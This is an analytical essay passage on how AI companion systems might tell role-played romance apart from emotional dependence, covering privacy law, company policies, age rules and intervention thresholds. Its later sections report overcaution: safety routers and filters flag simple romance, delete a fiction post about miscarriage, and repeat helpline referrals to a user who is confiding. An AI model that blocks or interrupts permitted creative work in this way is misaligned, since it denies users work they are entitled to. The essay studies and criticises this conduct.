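
The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to some kinds of personal data, often called special-category data. Article 9(1), as set out in a court document from *Schrems v Meta* (2024), prohibits processing data that reveal political opinions or religious beliefs, among other things, and data concerning health or a person's "sex life or sexual orientation", subject to the exceptions in Article 9(2). The article doesn't mention loneliness or emotional dependence, so a label for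 either is covered only if it also reveals something listed in Article 9(1).

The Court of Justice of the EU reads Article 9's list of sensitive data broadly. Its ruling of 1 August 2022 in C-184/20, a Lithuanian case, concerned officials' declarations of interests, which an ethics commission published online. A declaration could include a partner's name, from which a reader could deduce the official's sexual orientation. As Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains, the court held that Article 9 covers data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information". According to the law firm Wiggin, the court thought a narrower reading would draw an unjustified distinction between types of sensitive data. Reed Smith's *CJEU rules on interpretation of EU GDPR special categories of data* points out that the ruling leaves the limits of this protection unclear. A log in which a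 man plays love scenes with a male character could well be protected.

Later rulings make it harder to argue that a label falls outside the rule because it is only a guess. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even though some customers might have been buying for someone else. By the same reasoning, a label that indicates a mental-health problem could be health data even if the user had no such problem and was only writing fiction. It is less certain that emotional dependence on a chatbot counts as a health matter, but a careful company would probably assume it does when the label is based on lost sleep, withdrawal and distress.

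If Article 9 applies, the company can't rely only on its legitimate interest in safety, as it might for ordinary data. It also needs one of the exceptions listed in the article, and the most practical is usually the user's explicit consent. The people a detector is meant to find may be the least willing to consent. Some places outside the EU have similar rules. Washington State's My Health My Data Act (2023), for example, expressly covers health information that a company infers from other data by algorithm.

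The EU is revising the GDPR through a package called the Digital Omnibus. An early draft would have changed how the law treats sensitive data, but the European Commission removed that change before publishing its proposal. The chair of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, said she was "quite relieved", Newman (2025) reported in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October 2026. That position keeps the existing definition of personal data, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Negotiations on the final text come next. Wider exceptions for using sensitive data to develop and operate AI have been more contentious. In comments published by the Council,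 Latvia objected to creating an exception for a single technology.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules on emotion recognition, but they mostly don't apply to typed conversations. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, which come from technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices therefore exclude systems that infer emotion from the content of written text, but cover those that use a voice, a face or the rhythm of someone's typing. The definition covers a classifier that measures the tremor in a recording of "Don't leave me tonight", but not one that checks only the transcript.

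This matters because the Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, apart from medical and safety uses, and classes it as high-risk elsewhere. The Act's recitals justify these rules by questioning whether emotions can be inferred reliably, since people express them differently across cultures and situations. That doubt applies equally to text. Whether an inference uses biometric data is therefore a poor guide to how reliable or intrusive it is, and a company whose system falls outside the biometric definition still has to comply with the GDPR.

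### The Replika decision

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has already applied the GDPR to a companion chatbot. In its *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), it fined Luka, the US company behind Replika, €5 million. The EDPB's summary of the case, *AI*, explains that until February 2023 Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, had an inadequate privacy policy and had no age checks.

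Luka told the Garante that it didn't collect special-category data, because users shared such details spontaneously and this amounted to explicit consent. By that reasoning, anyone who confides in a companion has agreed to whatever analysis the company chooses to run. But explicit consent under the GDPR must be for a specified purpose, and a person who tells a companion about a breakup is looking for comfort, not a psychological profile. The decision doesn't settle the matter, since the EDPB's list of the provisions Luka infringed doesn't include Article 9.

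The Garante's press release, *AI*, reports that the regulator has opened a further inquiry into how Luka trained the model and notes that an appeal against the fine was pending. In 2023 the regulator had asked Luka for a plan to keep out minors and suggested that the plan might include analysing users' language, so even an authority that enforces privacy law may want a companion company to draw some inferences from intimate chats.

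### Ways to reduce the cost

A company has several ways to learn less about its users or keep less of what it learns. The table shows the different privacy risks that each one affects.

| Method | Collecting histories | Creating a label | Later use or disclosure | Deterring writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge only the current conversation | Avoids it | Still creates one, from less evidence | Reduces it if the label expires with the chat | Reduces it somewhat |
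| Store no label | No effect | Creates one briefly | Reduces it, but the text remains | Little effect unless users trust the promise |
| Run the classifier on the user's device | No effect if the provider's servers write the replies | Keeps the label from the provider | Reduces it | Reduces it somewhat |
| Analyse conversations only in aggregate | No effect | Produces no label for a named person | Reduces it | Reduces it somewhat |
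| Let users declare a story mode | No effect | Replaces a guess about fiction | Adds a record that the user writes such stories | Reduces it for users who trust the setting |
| Ask the user | No effect | Replaces a guess with an answer | No effect if the company saves the answer | May increase it if the question feels like an accusation |

Judging only the current conversation loses the most evidence. On a general assistant, as calculated earlier, dependence becomes more likely than not only after about three messages that are strong evidence of it. If a user sends them on three different nights, a system that starts afresh each night will never put the probability above about 1.3%. It would also miss relapses and users who gradually stop mentioning their friends. Limiting the system to one conversation still wouldn't make the inference harmless, given how much Wang, Keedy and colleagues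 could recover from a single chat.

A company that stores no labels can still run the classifier each time the user returns, if it keeps the text. But it can't check past decisions, so a writer who complains about an interruption may never learn why it happened. Phang and colleagues kept only the labels and had a similar difficulty. As a compromise, the company could delete each label after a few weeks, which is long enough to notice a pattern and correct a mistake.

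Running the classifier on a phone or laptop would let the user's own device detect a pattern and show a private message about it, but a model small enough to run there would probably make more errors. Nguyen and colleagues protected their participants by running openly available models on the researchers' own systems instead of sending transcripts to an outside company. At least one of those models, Kimi 2.6, is far too large for a phone. Even when the classifier runs on the user's device, the provider can work out the label if the device instructs the chatbot to reply differently.

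Anthropic's Clio, described in 2024, is designed to study usage without anyone reading individual chats. A Claude model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group, leaving out private details. Clio discards groups that represent too few users or conversations and checks the rest for remaining personal information. Anthropic used this method for its 2025 research on emotional conversations. With a similar aim, OpenAI analysed nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions without human involvement.

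Aggregate analysis can estimate how common romantic role-play is, which would help a company estimate how many of a detector's alarms are likely to be false. It can't help a user who hasn't slept, because its results don't identify anyone. The results also leave out small groups, so they may miss rare kinds of dependence. Anonymity depends on the company's rules as well as on the method. Anthropic has said that Clio helped it find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam and that it then removed their access, so the company can connect a pattern to particular accounts when it decides that safety requires it.

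With a declared story mode, the user tells the system that a scene is fiction, so nobody has to infer it from punctuation or plot. This would suit the Lisbon role-player. But a user who is ashamed of depending on a companion could turn the mode on to avoid questions, and a compulsive storyteller could truthfully leave it on for 19 hours. The system should therefore treat the setting as evidence that the words are fiction, but not as evidence that the user isn't dependent. It also shouldn't treat a love scene as sincere just because the user never found the setting.

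Asking the user a one-sentence question can replace weeks of surveillance, but it interrupts the story, and the user may not know the answer. Wang, Li and colleagues found that people with more attachment anxiety reported more emotional engagement with ChatGPT but weren't significantly more worried about relying on it. They asked about relying on it for tasks, so users might answer differently about affection. Even an inaccurate answer is better than a hidden label in one way, because the user knows what they have told the company.

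## Rules set by companies and legislators

If a written rule could settle in advance whether a chat is romantic fiction or a sign of emotional dependence, nobody would need to question users or analyse months of their chats. A company can ban explicit scenes for all users or bar anyone under 18 from romantic role-play, and a legislature can regulate any product capable of acting as a companion. These rules apply regardless of what a user means by "Don't leave me tonight". Other company rules depend on that meaning but leave the model to infer it.

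### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The version of 27 October 2025 gives each rule a level of authority (OpenAI, 2025). Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation, only OpenAI can change a system rule, and developers or users can change most of the rest.

The rule most relevant to dependence, "Respect real-world ties", forbids any relationship that undermines the user's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". It is a root rule, so a developer who builds a boyfriend app on OpenAI's models can't switch it off. The rule doesn't forbid romance as such. In one example, a user admits to developing romantic feelings for the model and asks if that is okay. In the approved reply, the model says it is, provided the feelings don't affect the user's real relationships or lead the user to withdraw from what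 matters in life. The model would break the rule if it said it returned the feelings and claimed to see the user as others never could.

All the examples under this rule are sincere conversations, not role-play. One of the forbidden replies to a lonely user includes "I wish I could be right there with you to hold you", which the courier could easily write to Inês from the boat. The rule also bars the model from flirting "proactively", so a courier who flirts because the user asked for a love story is probably acceptable. Another part of the Spec tells the model to go along with requests for role-play, but it has less authority, so the root rule would take priority if a role-played romance were causing the user to lose friends. That order seems right, although it only helps if the model can detect the harm.

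OpenAI's rule on sexual content restricts what the model writes, regardless of why the user wants it. The model shouldn't produce erotica except in "scientific, historical, news, artistic" or similar contexts. In OpenAI's example, a user who requests a steamy story about sex on a train gets a version without explicit detail, even though fiction seems like an artistic context. A novelist and a person who wanted a partner would presumably get the same answer.

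The fictional frame matters more to the rule against lying. When a user asks for invented government statistics for a satirical article, OpenAI doesn't count the answer as a lie, because the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. By the same reasoning, the courier can tell Inês that he loves her without lying, but it may be a lie if Tom says the same thing to a user who believes him.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

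The new guidance on memory could still make a difference to people who write romance. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the model shouldn't use a memory just because it has one, or treat a single request as a lasting preference. It should also distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. For example, a stored note that a user "is afraid of being abandoned" might really describe the character Inês. A model that followed the guidance would treat the note as an inference, since the user never said this about themselves, and would state its assumption or ask if the point mattered.

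Mowshowitz quotes a passage about choices that a user might later regret. The model may help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would decide as their decision. For example, it could mention the sister's unanswered calls, but it shouldn't end the romance because it predicts that the user would eventually want it to.

OpenAI's models don't always meet the aims in its Model Spec. According to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec usually describes behaviour OpenAI expects from its models within about three months, and training can miss unusual situations or teach the wrong lesson.

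### Anthropic's constitution and usage policy

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgement than OpenAI's Spec does. Its honesty standard applies to sincere assertions, so Claude isn't lying when it speaks a character's lines in a role-play the user set up. A company that builds on Claude can give it a persona with another name, but Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who asks directly and sincerely.

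The courier can say that he is a man if Inês asks whether he is a man or a ghost. But if Tom's user asks whether anybody is really there, Claude has to break character long enough to answer truthfully. The constitution leaves Claude to judge whether a question is part of the story or sincere.

A system prompt that Anthropic published in August 2025 was more specific about breaking character. It instructed Claude to keep track of whether it was role-playing, and to remind the person that it was an AI if that seemed necessary to prevent harm or if a long role-play seemed to be causing confusion about Claude's identity. Confusion is a poor sign of dependence, because a user may know that Tom is software and still be unable to sleep without talking to him. Only the instruction about harm would cover that user.

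The constitution's test for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. The member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI who had more energy for friends after talking to Solin probably would. Someone who kept deleting an app and downloading it again probably wouldn't, whether they returned for a companion or for a story. Claude can give emotional support while also helping the person find other sources of it.

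Anthropic's usage policy, effective September 2025, prohibits sexually explicit content. It covers depictions of sex as well as erotic chat, so an explicit scene is prohibited even if it is presented as a chapter.

### For minors, age decides

In December 2025, OpenAI updated its Model Spec with separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. They bar immersive romantic role-play even when the user frames it as fiction. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists "romantic or sexualized roleplay" among higher-risk areas, along with self-harm and dangerous activities. If the user is 16, the model doesn't have to work out whether Inês's words are the user's own, because it shouldn't play the courier in either case.

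Character.AI went further, announcing in October 2025 that under-18s would lose access to open-ended chat by 25 November. In the meantime, it limited them to two hours a day. It then offered them Stories, a guided format in which the user picks characters and a genre and makes choices as the plot unfolds. This keeps the fiction but removes most of the opportunity to confide in a character, because a user who can only choose what happens next can't easily bring up their own life.

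The New York State Senate's bill *S. 9051--B* (2026) would make a similar restriction law from 1 January 2027. For minors, it would prohibit outputs suggesting that a chatbot is "a real or fictional individual or character that is human". A chatbot could not play the courier for a 17-year-old, even though he is openly fictional. It could apparently still write a third-person chapter about him, if the chapter wasn't sexually explicit, because it wouldn't be presenting itself as anybody. The bill therefore distinguishes between playing a character and writing about one, which is much easier to see in a transcript than the difference between fiction and a relationship.

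The best argument for dropping the distinction is that nobody can yet draw it reliably, and a mistake may harm a 14-year-old more than an adult. Labelling a chat as fiction also offers weak protection. Sewell Setzer's chats carried a reminder that everything the characters said was made up, and some of the teenagers studied by Namvarpour and colleagues said role-play had affected their personalities and memories. The American Psychological Association, whose statement OpenAI published with its announcement, favours a more protective approach for younger users. A rule based on age also avoids subjecting teenagers to psychological assessment over the love scenes they write.

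Young writers can reasonably object to age rules. Teenagers have long written romantic fan fiction, and a 16-year-old can play Juliet at school. A school play isn't quite the same as a chatbot in a bedroom, because it has a script, a final performance and other people in the room. But an age rule treats a committed 17-year-old novelist like a lonely 13-year-old, and it stops protecting dependent users when they turn 18. It also denies role-play to someone like the teenager in Namvarpour's study who found it easier to describe real panic through a scene.

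Reactions to Character.AI's ban were mixed, even among young users. TechCrunch quoted one who was furious about the ban but also happy because it might finally end their addiction.

The objection seems strongest against a ban on all role-play and weaker against a ban on immersive romance alone, since a young writer can still draft a love story in the third person. But a teenager who can't stop writing adventure stories could lose just as much sleep without breaking the narrower ban.

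### Estimating age

Under a rule based on age, the uncertainty is instead about how old users are, because many never give their age and some lie about it. OpenAI has been introducing a model that predicts whether an account belongs to a minor, using signals such as the age of the account, the times of day it is active and the user's stated age. If the company isn't confident or lacks information, it applies the under-18 experience and lets adults verify their age.

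Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be adults. In Claude's constitution, it also asks Claude to adapt if there are signs that it is talking to a minor, but not to assume a user is a minor from inconclusive evidence.

Age should be easier to estimate than dependence, partly because minors are much more common than dependent users. Suppose 10% of a million users are minors, and an estimator identifies 90% of them while misclassifying 5% of adults. It correctly restricts 90,000 minors and wrongly restricts 45,000 adults, so two-thirds of its flags are right. Only 12% of the dependence detector's flags in the earlier example were right, although it made fewer errors per person. Age is also a fact that a document can confirm, while no document can show that someone isn't dependent on Tom.

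If the company is cautious and also restricts another 10% of adults whose age estimates are uncertain, 135,000 adults, or 15% of all adults, get the teenage version. Romance writers could be over-represented among them if the system treats school settings or late-night use as signs of youth. When Zaman and Garimella had a model infer traits from chat histories, it was least accurate on age bracket, though sorting adults into brackets is a different task from finding minors. Adults can correct an error by proving their age, but some will be reluctant to link an identity document to an account that contains love scenes.

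Legislators also differ over who should bear the uncertainty about a user's age. California's companion chatbot law imposes its duties towards minors only when the operator "knows" a user is a minor, so a company that never asks may have fewer duties. The New York bill would require operators to establish that a user is not a minor before offering the restricted features, and the user's own claim to be an adult wouldn't be enough. Operators would have to offer at least one method that doesn't rely on government identification or that lets the user stay anonymous to them, and would generally have to delete the information immediately after the check.

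### What counts as a companion chatbot

Statutes usually classify products, but a user can move from fiction to confession on the same product in one evening. Two examples show how the definitions work. The first is a hypothetical romance-writing tool that edits chapters, remembers the plot and plays the hero so that an author can try out dialogue. The second is a general assistant that somebody uses as a partner, as Vera did after she asked Claude for help with her dogs' food.

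The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots. It defines these as AI systems that converse in ordinary language, give "adaptive, human-like responses" and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions".

The definition in *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* covers a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user". A system meets the definition only if it does this by retaining information from earlier interactions to personalise later ones, asking "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions", and sustaining a dialogue about "matters personal to the user".

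The table gives the likely results, along with those for New York's bill on minors and a Chinese draft.

| Definition | Romance-writing tool | General assistant used as a partner |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| New York's Section 1700 | Probably not covered if the story stays fictional | Uncertain |
| New York's bill on minors | Covered | Covered |
| China's draft of December 2025 | Covered when it plays the hero | Covered if it simulates a personality and responds emotionally |

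California's law could cover a romance-writing tool because its definition includes chatbots "capable" of meeting a user's social needs. An author may want only better dialogue from the hero, but a hero who talks like a person and remembers last week's conversation could meet someone's social needs. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, technical assistance or "productivity and analysis related to source information", and writing a love scene doesn't clearly fit any of these. General assistants don't clearly qualify either, since people use them for much more than the exempt purposes. Before the governor signed the bill, Crowell & Moring warned in *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* that the definition might include website chatbots and virtual assistants. In *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*,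 the Future of Privacy Forum interprets the definition as focused on foreseeable use in emotional contexts, which would make the writing tool less likely to be covered.

New York's law comes closer to recognising fiction. The chatbot's hero may ask the heroine, unprompted, what she is afraid of, but her fears aren't personal to the user unless the user has borrowed them from life. The hero's relationship is also with the heroine, not the user. However, a court would probably look at how the company designed the tool, not at what one user disclosed in one session.

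It is harder to tell whether the law covers a general assistant. The assistant may remember the user and discuss personal matters for months, but its developer can argue that it wasn't designed to simulate a relationship. New York also exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. If the argument succeeded, the law would not cover Vera's companion Teddy, but it might cover a platform of fictional pirates because the pirates remember their users and ask about their feelings.

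California exempts some video game bots, but New York's definition has no such exemption. To qualify, a bot must be a feature of a game, talk only about the game, and be unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A courier in a spy game would qualify if he could talk only about boats and forged papers. He couldn't pursue the subject if the player mentioned a bad video call that morning. This is a sensible way to limit confiding without having to judge the player's state of mind, but it excludes serious fiction, since the courier may lose the exemption if the heroine can discuss her despair with him.

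### What the laws require

For adult users, the requirements on a covered chatbot are fairly light. California requires a notice that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. Someone who asks a writing tool to play a courier in 1942 is unlikely to be misled. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* requires notice whether or not the user would be misled. The operator must tell the user that they aren't communicating with a human at the start of an interaction, though this is required no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. A product could show this notice outside the chat window so that it doesn't interrupt the scene. The notice may do little for Tom's user, who already knows that Tom isn't human.

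New York and California also require a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including a referral to crisis services. New York's provision, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, applies to expressions "by a user", and California's applies if "the user expresses" such thoughts. Neither provision specifies whether this includes a farewell letter that a user writes as a fictional heroine.

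A cautious operator in California will probably treat the letter as a reason to show a helpline notice. A needless notice costs almost nothing, while people injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 each time. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many helpline referrals they issued. A platform with many tragic love stories could report a high number even if its users are not unusually distressed.

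Neither state's law on companions requires an operator to detect romantic dependence. China took a different approach in its 2026 rules on human-like AI services. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft in December 2025 covering services that simulate human personality, thinking and communication and interact emotionally with users. The draft would have required providers to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. Providers would also have had to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, make it easy to leave a companion, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor.

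The draft's definition doesn't depend on whether the user regards the exchange as a story. A role-played love scene could count as emotional interaction, while line edits to a manuscript probably wouldn't. Providers of covered services would need a detector like those described earlier, which would produce the same false alarms and intimate records. The two-hour reminder is simpler because it needs only a clock, and it would reach a compulsive storyteller as easily as someone in love with Tom.

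## Choosing a response when the model is unsure

Break reminders can run on a clock, but the model still has to write the next reply. Suppose that in the middle of the Lisbon scene the user types, "Don't leave me tonight. I don't know what I'll do if you go." This could be Inês's line to the courier. The user could also mean it personally, either because they can't face the night without the chatbot or because they are thinking about suicide. The model has to reply before the meaning is clear.

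### Five possible replies

The table shows five ways to answer, from the least intrusive to the most.

| Response | Sample |
|---|---|
| Continue the story | The courier looks at the clock, then at her hands. "The boat won't wait," he says, but he doesn't get up. |
| Ask an author's question | (He's wavering. Where should this scene go? Does he catch the boat?) |
| Step briefly out of character | (Pausing the story for a second. Is that all Inês, or is some of it you? Either is fine, and we can go straight back.) |
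| Talk about the attachment | I'd like to leave the story for a moment. It sounds as if you may be counting on these chats to get through the night. I'm an AI, and I can keep talking, but I'd like you to have a person to call as well. Who would you normally ring? |
| Offer crisis help | I need to ask you something outside the story. Are you thinking about hurting yourself? If you are, please contact someone now. In the US you can call or text 988, and in the UK you can ring Samaritans. |

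The author's question is useful when the evidence is weak. A co-writer might ask it anyway, so it barely disturbs a novelist, and it gives a user who wasn't really writing a chance to say so. It would be fair to call the question a covert psychological test if the company stored the answer as evidence about the user, but less fair if the model only used it to write the next paragraph.

Crisis help comes last because it interrupts the most, but whether the model offers it shouldn't depend on how dependent the user seems. A person can be suicidal without being attached to any chatbot. If a message may be a sincere hint of suicide, the model should ask about suicide immediately rather than try the gentler replies first.

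Mistaking a sincere message for play can be dangerous. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a user who enthusiastically says, after two nights without sleep, that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. OpenAI warned that ChatGPT might take this as play and reinforce the belief by exploring it with curiosity.

### The decision threshold

Let p be the probability that the user is dependent, C_false the cost of a needless intervention and C_miss the cost of missing a dependent user. If the model intervenes, it makes a mistake only when the user isn't dependent, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Intervening is therefore better when

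p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a needless intervention, the threshold for intervening is a 10% chance of dependence, or 1/(1 + 9). A flag from the detector described earlier is correct about 12% of the time, so it would be just enough to justify intervening.

This calculation assumes that the intervention prevents all the harm a miss would cause. If it prevents only half, C_miss falls from 9 to 4.5 in the formula and the threshold rises to about 18%, so the same flag would no longer be enough. If the intervention does dependent users as much harm as good, no probability justifies it. The threshold depends on how each response affects people as well as on how bad dependence is.

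### Why a question needs less evidence than a refusal

The responses have different harms and benefits, so each has its own threshold. The figures below are invented and are relative to the harm of leaving a dependent user without any response, which is set at 100. The table includes refusing to continue the romance, which some products do in response to a flag.

| Response | Cost to a user who isn't dependent | Net harm prevented for a dependent user | Better than doing nothing when p exceeds |
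|---|---|---|---|
| Author's question | 1 | 20 | 4.8% |
| Stepping out of character | 5 | 40 | 11.1% |
| Talking about the attachment | 15 | 50 | 23.1% |
| Refusing to continue | 30 | 30 | 50% |

At a probability of 12%, the question is worth asking and refusal is far from justified. Stepping out of character also clears its threshold, but the question is still the better choice. Stepping out of character carries a penalty 4 higher than the question's and prevents 20 more harm, so it becomes better only above 4/(4 + 20), or 16.7%. Talking about the attachment becomes better than stepping out of character at 50%. With these figures, refusal is never the best response, because it carries a higher penalty than talking and prevents less harm.

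The user's answer to the question is also evidence of whether they are dependent. Suppose 70% of dependent users would answer about themselves, for example by typing "I don't care about the boat, just stay", and 14% of other users would do so. If the probability of dependence was 12% before the question, a personal answer raises it to about 41%, and the model should step out of character. An answer about the plot lowers it to about 4.5%, and the model can continue the story.

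A compulsive storyteller would have a dozen ideas about the boat and answer the question easily, so it doesn't replace timed reminders like the breaks ChatGPT suggests during very long sessions. The question also loses its advantage if the model keeps asking it, since a novelist may welcome it once a chapter but resent it every ten messages.

Nobody has measured these downsides, and the ranking could change if, for example, talking about attachment humiliated people. The available evidence mostly concerns less tailored responses than those in the table, such as standard reminders, sudden changes to a companion and automatic switches to another model.

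### Reminders that the chatbot isn't human

Lawmakers in New York and elsewhere expect that regularly reminding people they're talking to a chatbot will discourage dependence. In February 2026, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that these reminders may not work and could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument. Their article is an opinion paper that draws on other people's research, not an experiment on reminders.

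Their best-supported point is that knowing a companion is artificial doesn't prevent attachment. They also suggest that a reminder could strengthen the attachment, since people confide in chatbots partly because software won't judge them or gossip about them, and confiding tends to make people feel closer. Both steps are plausible, but a notice might not have this effect on someone who sees it every evening and has stopped reading it.

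Reminders could also cause distress. A person who gets comfort from a companion may be sad that it isn't human, and a reminder brings this up when they are already lonely. The researchers fear that, in the worst case, a user who reads that the companion can't be reached in this reality may think of leaving this reality to join it. Campos-Castillo said that a young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message. This shows that the idea can occur to someone in crisis, but not that a reminder would cause it.

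The researchers don't want to abolish reminders that a chatbot isn't human. In an interview for *How to signal chatbots aren't human — without emotional harm* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo called for research on their wording and timing. The researchers expect reminders to do less harm in less emotional conversations. If that is right, a notice at the start of a session is safer than one directly after "Don't leave me tonight". It also wouldn't interrupt a fiction writer's scene.

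### When a companion changes overnight

Replika's removal of erotic role-play in early 2023 shows how restricting content can affect a relationship. *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023) describes Travis Butterworth, a 47-year-old who turned to the app when the pandemic temporarily closed his leather business. He designed a pink-haired companion named Lily Rose. Over three years, they went from friends to lovers and often role-played, with messages such as "I kiss you passionately". For someone like Butterworth, the erotic scenes were both fiction and part of how the couple spent time together.

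Replika gave no advance notice of the change. Users could still talk to their companions, but a study by Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that some felt their companion was no longer the same individual, mourned it and suffered worse mental health.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern across many products. The study compiled 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company changed or ended a companion that people were already using. For 19 of them, the researchers could compare daily Reddit posts before and after the change, using unrelated communities to account for wider trends. Software classified the posts for signs of distress.

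After an average change, the odds that a post contained suicidal expression rose by 11.5%, and the odds of anxiety rose by 10.1%. If 1% of posts had contained suicidal expression before, about 1.1% would afterwards. When the company removed something that sustained the relationship, such as a particular model or a kind of intimacy, the increase in the odds of suicidal expression was 46% larger than after changes that left such features in place, and the increase for loneliness was 35% larger. Stress tended to subside over the following days.

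These figures count posts labeled by a classifier, so they don't show how many people were affected or attempted suicide. Distressed users may also have posted more than contented ones. Most of the product changes were included in the study only because users had reacted badly, so the average reaction to all product changes is probably milder. Still, companies made 15 of the 30 changes at least partly for safety or to comply with regulation or other outside rules. A company that intervenes to protect dependent users could harm some of them.

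How a company makes a change seems to matter. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a warning before the end of an immersive AI interaction reduced feelings of loss, especially in more attached users. In their own Reddit data, advance notice made no clear difference to the immediate reaction, but practical help did, such as a way to export conversations or keep using the old model for a while. Without such help, the increase in the odds of loneliness was 49% larger. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), which examined five Reddit communities, recommends giving users an explicit ending so that they aren't left wondering whether the companion is gone.

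After the protests over GPT-4o in August 2025, OpenAI brought the model back for paying users, then retired it in February 2026. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), users called its successors "cold" and "robotic". A cooler model might help a dependent user by weakening the bond, but the change can also cause distress. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes an isolated person who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion. After an update made its replies distant, this user felt rejected and manipulated, and grieved. The user then stopped using the companion altogether, and the account doesn't mention anyone who took its place.

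A single out-of-character message is a much smaller change than any of these, and it may be harmless. But the research gives a reason to keep the same tone when stepping out of the story, explain the pause, and let the user return.

### Switching models in mid-conversation

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a router, a component that sends some messages to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", the system might switch to a model better suited to them (quoted in Willison, 2025). It decided message by message, the switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. The Decoder points out that OpenAI had first presented the idea as a safeguard for "acute distress", so the test covered many more conversations than the original description implied.

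TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that many paying users were furious. Some were writing fiction. In *GPT-4o Keeps Switching to Other Models*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a writer complained that they had to select GPT-4o several times before it stayed selected, and that the model then changed again and broke the flow of a story. The model menu may have been at fault as well as the safety router. Another thread, *New content filters are crippling creative writting and narrative role-playing*, objected that filters were flagging even simple romance. Its proposals included an adult creative mode, filtering that considered context, and an explanation whenever the system flagged something.

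A forum user wrote characters who discussed a miscarriage, and the system deleted the post. In *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, the user explained that they had had five miscarriages themselves. The scene was fiction, but it probably mattered to the user because of those losses. A system that looked for either a story or a personal loss would have found both, and neither was a reason to delete the post.

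The switching didn't necessarily suit attached users either. In *GPT 5 and 5 instant guardrails, censorships and re-routings*, someone who said a chatbot had twice saved their life complained that they could no longer confide in it without getting helpline numbers. They had already called those numbers and found the people who answered "cold and nasty". *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that sudden refusals and scripted referrals can cause psychological harm because a person in distress may experience them as rejection.

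Forum complaints can't show whether the router did more harm than good, because a person who received a careful reply and then called a friend had little reason to post about it. But they do show that false alarms harm other users as well as novelists, and that a user correctly identified as dependent can still get an unhelpful response.

A better crisis response would take account of what the person has already tried. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tests how chatbots behave when a suicidal user turns down a referral up to ten times. Using clinical guidelines and expert advice, it checks whether replies name specific sources of help, admit the chatbot's limits, ask what is stopping the user from seeking help, and persist more when the danger is greater. Asking the person who had found the helplines cold what was stopping them might have led to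 a conversation about a doctor or a friend, which repeating the number was unlikely to do.

### An adult's choice with no visible harm

In late 2025, Yurina Noguchi, a Japanese woman, held a wedding with Klaus, an AI persona based on her favourite video game character. Psychiatric Times' *Falling in Love With a Chatbot* (2026) describes the ceremony, which included vows and a tiara but was not legally binding. The description doesn't suggest that she has lost sleep, work or friends. People disagree about whether a model playing a persona like Klaus should do anything about such a relationship.

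Joanne Jang, who led model behaviour at OpenAI, wrote in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships* that ChatGPT should by default be warm without trying to form emotional bonds. Two readers disagreed in their replies. One described people in these relationships as "adults with agency" who weren't confused about what they were doing, and suggested age checks for the real safety problems. The other told OpenAI it had no right to interfere with "my relationships, real or imagined".

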